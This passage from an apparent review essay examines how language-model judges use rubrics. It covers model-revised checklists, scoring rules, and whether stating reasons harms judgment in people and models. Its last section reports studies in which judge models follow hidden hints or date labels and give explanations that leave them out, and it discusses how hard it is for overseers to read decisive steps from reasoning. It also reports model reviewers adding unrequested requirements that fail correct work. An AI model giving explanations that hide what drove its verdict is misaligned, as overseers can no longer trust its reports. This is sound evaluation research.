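The credit adds up to three, the number of flawed reports caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of correct reports failed. Check A must stay because it alone catches report 1. Removing C lets the correct report pass, and the remaining checks still catch all three flawed reports because B also catches report 3. Removing B instead would also leave all three caught, since A catches report 2 and C catches report 3. But removing both B and C lets report 3 through, so the developer has to recalculate credit and blame after each deletion.

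For most problems, calculating Shapley values exactly means going through every possible combination of contributors. This shortcut needs only one pass over the answers the judge has already given. But it needs labelled examples, and a check for a flaw that doesn't appear in them gets no credit, however important it is.

### When a model reviews its own rubric

Developers commonly ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues tested this on the security rubrics over four rounds. The original hand-written checks passed 97.2% of correct reports. With Opus as the reviewer, the final checks passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Haiku's revision passed 5.6%, and Sonnet's passed 63.9%.

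The reviewers had added requirements that weren't in the task, mainly for advice on fixing the weaknesses. The number of checks requiring such advice rose from one in the original rubric to between 11 and 13 after four rounds. For the system with the payroll folder, the judge gave the same three "No" answers to every correct report and to the one that didn't mention the missing logs, so no rule for combining the answers could have separated that report from the correct ones.

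The researchers also started from a better model-written rubric. They had given Opus a set of 36 reports with pass or fail labels, along with the verdicts from its first draft of the rubric, and asked it to work out the standard behind the labels. Opus made advice on fixes optional and added a check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. This one revision raised correct passes from 5.6% to about 83%.

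Later reviews undid some of this. Opus deleted what it called "the vague completeness check" from nearly every rubric. The share of unplanned omissions that the rubric caught then fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. For the payroll system, Opus objected that the check hinted at nonexistent weaknesses in security keys. But the researchers had written test reports, which Opus had never seen, about such a weakness. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a closed list of expected items, with almost the same result.

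Across all the revisions, the reviewers deleted 186 checks, including 78 that had each been the only check to catch a particular flawed report. Only two of the deleted checks had ever contributed to failing a correct report. Rubrics also got worse when the reviewer had to keep the number of checks constant, so length itself wasn't the problem. When reviewers could only delete or merge checks, their revisions didn't make the rubrics meaningfully worse on the security reports, but on SummEdits they still lowered the share of good summaries passed from 78.4% to 70.6%.

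Having a model test the rubric on examples it wrote itself didn't help either. In one experiment, the model wrote sample reports along with the verdicts they should get, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts. The rubric still failed 94% of the real correct reports, because the model had written its good examples to the same mistaken standard as the rubric.

The researchers tried several ways to screen the changes before accepting them. The most reliable method combined two rules. One froze every check that came from a person or from labelled examples. The other used credit and blame to block any new check that failed a correct report and any deletion of the only check that caught a flawed one. On systems reserved for testing, this method kept nine of ten rubrics within five points of their starting quality. The exception was Sonnet's rewritten completeness check, which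 the software comparing old and new checks didn't recognise as a rewrite of a frozen one. Correct passes fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

This is useful protection for a team that has to keep revising its rubrics. But it mostly kept the rubrics from getting worse, and leaving them unchanged would have done the same. The large improvement came from the 36 labelled reports.

### Weighted sums against the judge's own verdict

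*DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran the closest equivalent to Meehl's comparison, using four models from 2023. Each model scored two answers on several criteria and proposed a weight for each criterion. Then either a program calculated the weighted sums, or the model read its own scores and gave each answer an overall score.

The weighted sum agreed better with human preferences for all four models on all four benchmarks, excluding pairs that people had called a tie. This resembles Goldberg's finding with clinical psychologists. For GPT-4, the best of the four judges, the advantage was only 1.6 to 5.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the models' weak arithmetic, which is much less of a problem now.

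Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, got the opposite result when they used the verdicts to train a model. A stronger model first wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, labelling the items essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers of the model in training. In one version, it answered yes or no to each item, and a program calculated

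score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets item i and wᵢ is the item's weight, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional. In the other version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The table shows the trained model's scores on a medical and a scientific benchmark.

| Benchmark | Author of the rubrics | Weighted sum | Judge's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
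| Medicine | o3-mini | 25.6% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 29.8% | 31.9% |
| Science | o3-mini | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Science | GPT-4o | 30.3% | 36.6% |

The overall rating with the rubric beat the weighted sum every time. In science, the weighted sum did no better than an overall rating without any rubric, which scored 34.1%. The weights may not have mattered much. In a separate medical test where the judge gave overall ratings, removing the weights changed the score only from 37.2% to 37.6%, much as we would expect from Dawes's work on equal weights.

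However, the two judges differed in more than how they reached a verdict from the checklist answers. The judge that gave an overall rating never answered the items one by one, and it could use ten levels, while the other judge could only answer yes or no to each item. The finer scale may account for some of the overall-rating judge's advantage.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changed how the judge scored the medical criteria but kept their wording the same. It reports two scores for each trained model. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on doctor-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to get emergency care.

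| Training score | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge's overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

In a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a serious omission. If an answer meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria but leaves out the emergency advice, it scores 0.9. If that advice is one of four criteria that earn credit only when all four are met, the answer loses credit for all four and scores 0.6. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a similar idea. It maps which criteria depend on which, so that an answer gets no credit for building on a step it got wrong.

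The groups did better than the sum, which may be because the judge could consider related criteria together. The judge read all the criteria in a group and gave one verdict, so no program combined separate answers. In a related version with rewritten groups, partial credit worked about as well as requiring every criterion in the group. The result therefore doesn't show that all-must-pass is a good rule within small groups.

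The gains were also limited. Every version left the model less appropriate than before training. In science, where the criteria required real derivations, grouping the original criteria and using an overall score each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost with the weighted sum.

These two studies measure how well a score trains a model, so they test the accuracy of verdicts only indirectly. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) compared model verdicts with those of human experts on requests from inside a company. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

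| How the judge reached its verdict | Summarising | Writing new content |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at once | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall verdict with a checklist as a guide | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Answers on each criterion, then a formula | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Answers on each criterion, then an overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Answering each criterion separately made the judge worse on summaries, where a checklist used only as a guide worked best, but much better on new content. In both tasks, the judge that had answered every criterion agreed better with the experts when it then gave its own verdict than when a formula combined its answers. Kahneman likewise recommends that people assess each criterion before giving their own overall verdict.

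### Fitting the rule to people's ratings

A developer can also learn the rule from human ratings. In an early example, *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to judge conversations between users and a technical help assistant. They asked it nine questions about each conversation. Eight were about qualities such as conciseness and use of sources, and one was about the user's overall satisfaction. GPT-3.5 answered each separately, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each possible answer.

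A small neural network then learned to predict how a particular person would answer. Some of its settings were shared across all 24 human raters and others were specific to each rater, so it could learn that one person rarely gives top marks. Its final prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If it gave ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the prediction was 2.9.

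The typical error in predicting satisfaction fell below half a point on the four-point scale, about half the error of GPT-3.5's unadjusted ratings. Adjusting the satisfaction rating alone helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the other eight questions. The training data contained 741 sets of ratings, about 82 times the number of questions. That is far more than Dawes's rule of thumb requires for a weighted sum, though a network has many more settings to learn.

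Fitting is especially good at removing a consistent bias. Rao and Callison-Burch found that most of their judges gave lower marks than people did on six of seven sets of graded material, and they note that a layer like Hashemi and colleagues' would correct this difference. But fitting can't recover information that the judge didn't detect. If a judge answers "Yes" whether or not maintenance costs are missing, no weight on that answer can distinguish the two cases.

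Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead learn how much each criterion should count from the pattern of the judge's answers. They borrow a model that exam designers use, in which the probability of a "Yes" on criterion i depends on the overall quality q of the work:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(q − bᵢ)))

Here bᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion and aᵢ is how sharply it separates good work from bad. The estimate of q depends on a weighted sum of the answers, in which each "Yes" counts aᵢ, so a criterion that good and bad work meet equally often counts for almost nothing. In training, this method scored 1.7 points higher on average than adding up assigned points. But a criterion that sharply separates good work from bad isn't necessarily important. If careful writers tend to number their pages, for example, page numbers could get a high weight.

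### Do formulas help models as much as people?

Studies of people favour combining answers by formula over making an overall judgment. This finding applies only partly to language models. Formulas did better with 2023 models, but in newer comparisons the model's own overall verdict has usually matched or beaten a simple sum of its checklist answers. The evidence is limited, and the training experiments changed both the form of the answers and the rule for combining them, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule.

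One likely reason is that models are less prone to the inconsistency that, in the lens model, makes human judges much less accurate. When Asgari and colleagues ran the same rubric twice, at most 3.2% of the judge's answers changed. A model can still weigh criteria differently from case to case, but some of that variation may be sensible, such as not penalizing a harmless inference in a faithful answer.

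The targets also differ, since most tests of judge models compare their verdicts with people's opinions rather than with a later outcome. If those people formed their opinions holistically, a holistic judge may agree with them partly because it shares their habits, good or bad. A formula could be closer to the truth and still agree with them less.

All-must-pass is fully mechanical, so the same answers always produce the same verdict, but with the model-written security checks it rejected nearly every correct report. The formulas that beat clinicians were mostly sums, in which several good scores could outweigh one bad one. All-must-pass makes sense when every item is essential and the judge rarely gets one wrong, as with a short list of safety requirements. On a long list of desirable qualities, each item adds another chance to reject good work.

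A developer can test different ways of combining the answers on a few dozen labelled examples, without settling which is best in general. Once a judge has answered each item for those examples, a program can apply every fixed rule to the stored answers with very little computation. Only asking the judge for an overall verdict requires another request to the model.

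## When putting reasons into words makes judgment worse

Better criteria would fix a rubric that misses a criterion or includes checks that are too strict, but some qualities may be hard to write down at all. A judge who must give reasons may then put more weight on what is easy to describe and less on what she notices but can't name. For example, someone explaining why she likes a song may talk about the lyrics even though the singer's voice moved her.

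A simple model shows how much this could cost. Suppose the true quality of a jam is S + 2U, where S is a feature people can easily describe, such as sweetness, and U is one they can't. Both are standardised. If writing down reasons makes a judge ignore U, the correlation between her ratings and true quality falls from 1 to

(1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between S and U. The result is 0.76 if ρ is 0.5, 0.45 if the two features are unrelated, and 0.21 if ρ is −0.3. Giving reasons does the most harm when the things that are easy to praise tend to go with lower quality.

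### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who describe the procedure for teaching purposes, give the ranks as 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the control group wrote about why they had chosen their major. The experimenter threw these pages away, and all the students rated the jams.

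The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the control group's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for the students who had given reasons. Those students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, so the reasons themselves had led them away from the experts.

According to The MIT Press Reader, the jam study had a design weakness. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have confused the jams or relied on whatever they could remember. In an early version of the study, five students wrote their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to draw a conclusion.

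In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched "expert opinion", which meant other students' evaluations of the courses, less well than the control group's choices did. If those evaluations were overall impressions, students who chose by overall impression had an advantage.

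Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each of the two results. Analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, whereas rating many attributes makes the options look more alike. Suppose a student gives the teacher of course A a 9 and the teacher of course B a 3, then rates both courses 6 on nine other attributes. Averaging all ten ratings gives 6.3 for A and 5.7 for B. Course A still scores higher, but a little noise in the ratings could now reverse the order. The student could prevent this by giving teaching more weight, provided she knew how much it mattered to her.

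### Posters and later regret

It isn't obvious that people should like the same jam as the experts, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether people stayed happy with what they had chosen. They showed 43 female students two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, alone in the room, picked one to keep. An experimenter telephoned them about 25 days later.

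| | Control group | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (standardised) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

In their written reasons, students listed about two good points and only one bad point for each humorous poster. For the art posters, the good and bad points were more nearly equal. Yet the control group far preferred the art, so whatever made it appealing was apparently hard to put into words. The ratings of the students who wrote reasons closely followed those reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93.

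Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons faded once the posters were on the wall, and the students' original tastes returned. This part of the explanation is less certain. If regret came from choosing the wrong poster, students who gave reasons but still chose an art poster should have been as happy as the control group. They were less satisfied than the control group, though the gap was smaller than for those who chose a humorous poster. These groups were small and formed by the students' own choices, so the comparison is only suggestive.

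Giving reasons also seemed to do less harm to students who knew more about art. Among students who had taken few art courses, average satisfaction was 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 among those who gave reasons. Among students who had taken more, the figures were 0.14 and −0.02. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but it fits earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of people who knew a lot. Knowledgeable people tend to think of reasons that agree with one another, so it matters less which ones come to mind.

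Wilson and colleagues don't conclude that people should avoid giving reasons. They expect little harm when people explain why they like something like a can opener, because the reasons they can state are probably the real ones. Even a wrong reason does no harm if it supports the same judgment as the feeling it is supposed to explain.

### Describing a face

Faces are another thing people know well but describe badly. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed participants a video of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber in writing. Those participants were later worse at picking him out of a line-up, an effect the researchers called verbal overshadowing.

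Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories at once. Participants watched the 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and then looked at eight faces. They also spent 20 minutes on a crossword. The first round accidentally put the crossword at a different point than in the experiment being copied, so the researchers decided, before analysing any results, to run a second round with the intended order in many of the laboratories. The first round's order matched another of the 1990 experiments, although that one had a ten-minute gap.

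| Order after the video | Laboratories | Original effect on correct choices | Replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe, wait, line-up | 31 | −22 points | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Wait, describe, line-up | 22 | −25 points | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

The effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. The experiment doesn't show which interval matters, because changing the order alters the gaps both before and after the description. This makes the results less useful to the police, because real witnesses often wait before describing a suspect and again before seeing a line-up, and neither round tested that combination.

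It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory or made them more cautious about picking someone. When participants who had described him made an error, they were more likely than the control group to say that he wasn't in the line-up. He was in every line-up, so caution could only lower their scores. A fair test would include line-ups without the robber, where caution would help.

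*Why Do Words Hurt* reports that other researchers have found verbal overshadowing with colours, music and voices. But *When Do Words Hurt?* found that the demands of the final memory test can weaken or even reverse the effect. A teacher grading an essay is also less exposed to it than an eyewitness, because she can look at the essay again after writing her comments.

### The claim that unconscious thought works better

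The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further and argued that people make better complex decisions when something distracts them from thinking. In a well-known experiment, participants read roughly 40 facts about four cars, one at a time in random order. The best car was chosen by 60% of those who then solved anagrams but only 25% of those who deliberated, which is no better than guessing. Dijksterhuis proposed that unconscious thought can weigh more information than conscious thought.

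The claim hasn't held up. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 participants, which varied the difficulty of the distraction, the time allowed and the complexity of the choice. About 60% of participants chose the best option regardless of how they decided. A meta-analysis found that the supporting evidence came mostly from small studies.

The original test also put the people who deliberated at a disadvantage, because they had to work from memory, without the written table of facts that a car buyer would normally make. The experimenters decided which car was best, and in some studies they gave cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. When later researchers asked participants how much each feature mattered to them, they found that most had chosen the car their own ratings favoured, whether or not they had deliberated.

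Wilson and Schooler's finding doesn't depend on Dijksterhuis's theory, because stating reasons can distort a preference even if no unconscious process improves it.

### Which of these effects appear in language models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this psychological research in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* to predict where chain of thought would make language models less accurate. They took six kinds of task on which deliberation makes people worse, and expected it to harm models only where the cause of the human failure would also apply to a model. Reasoning sharply lowered performance on three of the six.

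In the first task, the model saw strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar and judged whether new strings followed it too. People do worse at this if they try to state the rules. In one comparison, GPT-4o was right 94.0% of the time when it answered immediately and 62.5% when it reasoned first. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o's immediate answers, although the two models also differ in other ways.

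The second task was to match a photograph of a face to another of the same person. All six models did worse after reasoning, though one model's drop could be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 97.8% to 94.8%, which more than doubled its errors. People recognise a face largely by how its parts fit together, but a description tends to list the parts one by one.

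The third task involved exceptions to a rule. The model sorted ten vehicles into two groups, saw the right answer after each guess, and repeated the list until it got every vehicle right. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so the model could look up the earlier answer for that colour in its prompt.

| Model | Passes needed, answering at once | Passes needed, reasoning first |
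|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

When GPT-4o used reasoning, it levelled off at about eight correct answers for every ten vehicles, the same score it would get by applying the 80% rule to every vehicle. Its prompt contained all the right answers, but the rule was easier to argue for.

The other three human effects mostly didn't carry over:

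- People get worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. GPT-4o was close to guessing on this task without reasoning, so it had little accuracy to lose, and reasoning raised its score on one set of problems from 53.2% to 93.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro started at 73.2% on the same set and fell to 68.2%.
- People judge when water will spill from a tilted cup better by imagining the movement than by talking it through. The models have no experience of tilting cups, and reasoning made no significant difference to them.
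- People in one of Dijksterhuis's experiments chose worse apartments after deliberating about 48 facts that had each flashed up for a second. The models had 320 facts in front of them, and reasoning generally helped. On the easiest choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95%.

The apartment task is the closest of the six to using a rubric, since the model has to weigh many stated features. But the researchers had defined the best apartment as the one whose features had the highest average rating, so adding up the features was bound to work. Others have also struggled to replicate Dijksterhuis's results, so there may be no effect in people for models to reproduce.

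The evidence for Liu and colleagues' two-part test is weaker than the "overwhelming" support they claim. They had to run the experiment to learn that a model was near chance on contradictions, so they couldn't have applied that part of the test in advance. They also acknowledge that changing the tasks to suit models may have removed some of the human effects. Their approach is still a good way to find failures. Their conference poster compares their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of answers with and without chain of thought, and theirs include significantly more failures, and larger ones.

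### Thinking modes in 2026

The models in that study date from 2024. Many newer models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before they answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy commonly rises at first as the reasoning gets longer, then falls.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The HiToM benchmark has questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, in stories where some characters lie. The ToMATO benchmark uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states.

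| Without reasoning / with reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7% / 74.7% | 82.2% / 81.7% | 79.7% / 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% / 54.9% | 78.2% / 74.9% | 76.3% / 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, both modes | 55.8% / 48.1% | 70.5% / 64.8% | 67.4% / 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, both modes | 58.6% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 71.4% | 75.4% / 77.5% |

In every pair, reasoning lowered scores on ToMATO and raised them on ToMBench. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest. A moderate amount of reasoning still helped DeepSeek-V3, whose score rose from 66.5% to 72.3% when it was asked to think step by step.

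Some of the harm may come from the limit on output length. Where they could, Gong and colleagues limited each output to 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. That is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at that length, so perhaps some of the wrong answers came from models that reached the limit before they could answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which is consistent with this explanation.

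Reasoning can also hurt on tasks that are easy to put into words. In *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), models had to say whether a string of letters reads the same forwards and backwards. Turning on thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 95.2% to 88.6% but hardly changed Gemma4-31B's. The criterion for a palindrome fits in one short sentence, so difficulty putting it into words can't explain the drop. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers two other explanations. One is that each extra step of reasoning adds another chance of error, and the other is that models have a limited capacity to attend to what they have already written.

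*BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with commonsense questions about what a speaker means when the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and some whose wording hides a trick. The model's first answer was sometimes right, and further reasoning gave the model a chance to abandon it.

### Reasoning and stating criteria

These experiments show that reasoning can lower a model's accuracy, but not that written criteria can, because none of them had models write criteria.

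Most of the human studies don't test written criteria either. The jam tasters explained their reactions to particular jams after tasting them, whereas explicit judgment requires the judge to fix her criteria beforehand. Describing a bank robber involves no criteria. The closest test comes from Wilson and Schooler's second study, in which one group evaluated every attribute of every course. They covered all the items, as a judge with a rubric would, and still agreed less with expert opinion. But they then made their own choice instead of combining the ratings by a rule, which is the step with the strongest support in studies of human prediction.

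Several of the experiments on judge models described earlier do test criteria. Those judges were sometimes less accurate when they used rubrics they had written themselves. The criteria were probably bad, since better criteria from someone else usually helped.

The effect of reasoning on a judge's scores varies too. It helped *RubricEval*'s judges but made GPT-4o-mini less accurate on Jeong and colleagues' misleading pairs. When judge models chose the wrong answer on those pairs, they had often described its flaw correctly. This seems different from the jam study, where the students' ratings followed their reasons.

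We don't yet know whether some kinds of quality are impossible to write down as criteria for judge models. An experimenter could take jokes or poems that many people have rated and have a model score them in four ways: immediately, after free reasoning, with criteria it wrote itself, and with criteria from a professional editor. If even the editor's criteria made the model agree less with readers, and more careful drafts didn't help, the quality would probably be hard to put into words, no matter who wrote the criteria.

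### Where to expect harm

The risk is highest when quality is a matter of perception or taste, as with jams, posters and faces, and plausibly humour and prose style. Learning the right vocabulary may reduce the risk. Professional tasters have words for distinctions that students can only sense, so an expert's list of criteria might help where a beginner's own list does harm.

The next warning sign is that a rule has exceptions. A rule that a good essay states its thesis in the opening paragraph may be right for most essays and wrong for a few excellent ones. But studies of clinical prediction have found that people who overrule a formula tend to make the opposite mistake and see too many exceptions. In the vehicle task, unlike in clinical prediction, each exception came up again after the model had learned the right answer to it. A judge has good grounds for departing from a general criterion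 when she has seen how the same kind of case turned out before.

Expertise that people can't put into words is harder to identify. An experienced editor may sense that a chapter drags before she can say why. But being unable to explain a feeling is no evidence that the feeling is accurate. Doctors' overall impressions of Hodgkin's biopsies barely predicted survival. The MIT Press Reader notes that Malcolm Gladwell, whose book *Blink* celebrates snap judgments, did no better than chance at predicting from videos which marriages would last. Only a record of past verdicts and outcomes can show whether an expert's impression deserves weight.

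Where these warning signs are present, the order of the steps matters. In the poster study, stating reasons changed the overall ratings that students gave afterwards, which suggests a drawback to Kahneman's advice to leave intuition until the end. Recording an overall impression first would avoid this, but it might influence the ratings that follow. Two people can avoid both problems if one gives an overall rating and the other scores the criteria. A developer using a judge model can do the same with two separate sessions.

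## Whether the written criteria really decide, and how they are gamed

Someone who oversees a judge usually sees the criteria and the verdict, but not how the judge got from one to the other. A manager may write "reliability" at the top of her list and then hire an applicant because he made her laugh. If the criteria didn't produce the verdict, correcting them won't correct later verdicts. If they did, and a developer trains a model on those verdicts, the training rewards whatever satisfies the list, including answers that fit its wording but miss its purpose.

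### The weights people say they use

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12%, although all four were identical. Shoppers explained their choices by qualities of the fabric, such as the knit, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

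Since the stockings didn't differ, the experiment shows that people can give false reasons, but not how often they do so when the options really differ. Researchers can test this better with a judge who has already made many decisions. They ask her how much weight she gives each criterion, fit a weighted sum to her past verdicts, as Goldberg did with clinical psychologists, and compare the two sets of weights. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed early studies of this kind in 1971 and found that judges tended to overstate the weight they gave to minor criteria and understate how much they relied on one or two major ones. In later experiments by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, many people who couldn't state their weights accurately could still pick them out from a set that included other people's, so part of the difficulty may be in expressing priorities as numbers.

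Some of the gap between stated and fitted weights is also statistical. When criteria are positively correlated, different weights give much the same ranking, so it is hard to infer a judge's weights from her verdicts. Her own account could then be right even if it differs from the fitted weights. Researchers can avoid this by inventing cases in which the criteria vary independently.

### What models leave out of their explanations

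In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They added a hint toward one answer to the prompt, for instance by making "(A)" the right choice in every worked example. The models often followed the hint and wrote explanations that didn't mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same kind of omission in models trained to reason at length.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to six judge models, most of them from 2024. Each judge chose between two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped the labels. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each judge picked the first answer when that answer was labelled 2025 rather than 1950, and how often the judge's reason mentioned the date.

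| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Date mentioned | Creative writing: shift | Date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

A date has some relevance to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But a judge with that concern had good reason to say so, and two of these four never did. The shift on creative writing, where the judges hardly mentioned the date, is harder to defend.

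Even a reason that appears in the explanation may have no effect on the verdict. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace discussion in which one analyst disagreed with everyone else on a question such as customer retention, and backed the claim with an impossibly narrow margin of error. When six models were shown only the analyst's claim and asked to review the statistics, they caught the retention error at least 95% of the time. In the full discussion, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half the time or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called the interval "suspicious" but still gave the analyst significant weight.

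Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on the bad statistics also relied somewhat less on valid ones. That standard seems too strict. The checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on the analyst from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid, on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst). It raised both figures for Qwen 32B. Written criteria changed what these models concluded, but not reliably in the intended direction.

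Reading the reasoning more closely may not help much. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models solve maths problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model wrote a sentence questioning whether the setup contained an error, which changed nothing. In a similar sentence, it questioned the position of a single point and found a sign error it had made earlier, which raised the chance of its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. Judge models that read the solutions were better than a simple baseline at finding the steps that mattered, but fell far short of what was possible given the noise in the measurements. An overseer who reads a judge's reasoning to find the decisive criterion faces the same difficulty, although the study tested maths solutions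 rather than verdicts on essays.

### Changing one criterion and judging again

A more direct test is to change or remove one criterion, keep the answer and the rest of the prompt the same, and see whether the verdict changes. The experimenter also has to repeat the unchanged prompt, because some verdicts change by chance. Reversing the only criterion should reverse the verdict. Removing one of several should change the verdict only if that criterion was decisive, so this test can miss a criterion that matters if the answer also fails another one.

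Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, came close to this on 1,000 medical conversations. They kept each response fixed and reversed the meaning of one criterion. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of responses by one model and 32.2% of those by another. When they instead kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to meet it with one written to violate it, the judge's verdicts differed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

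These figures probably make judge models look worse than they are. The judge is a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses, though the researchers checked them. Reversing a criterion also doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. If "recommends the correct dose" becomes "recommends a wrong dose", a response that gives no dose fails both, so a careful judge wouldn't change its verdict.

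Newer judges do respond to the criteria. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked four inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whether an AI agent's recorded actions complied with a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewording policies in ways that three annotators confirmed kept the meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the rate at which the judges contradicted themselves on identical prompts. Moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive rewording for three of the four models.

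Weng and colleagues say that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength", but in their own results the judges react much more strongly to real ones. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from rewording. The cosmetic effect is still large enough to matter when a developer compares two agents whose safety scores differ by a few points.

A judge can respond to each criterion and still weigh them in its own way. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of stated and inferred weights on a large scale, with 21 judge models and about 50,000 pairs of answers. Each judge picked a winner and, separately, said which answer had more of each of 87 qualities. Two judges were excluded because they depended heavily on the order of the answers. The other 19 agreed on 85.9% of the qualities even when they picked different winners. On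 one pair of home workout plans, the judges split 11 to 8 although all of them found the same plan more specific. They agreed less about the qualities that matter most, with only 64.2% agreement on factual accuracy.

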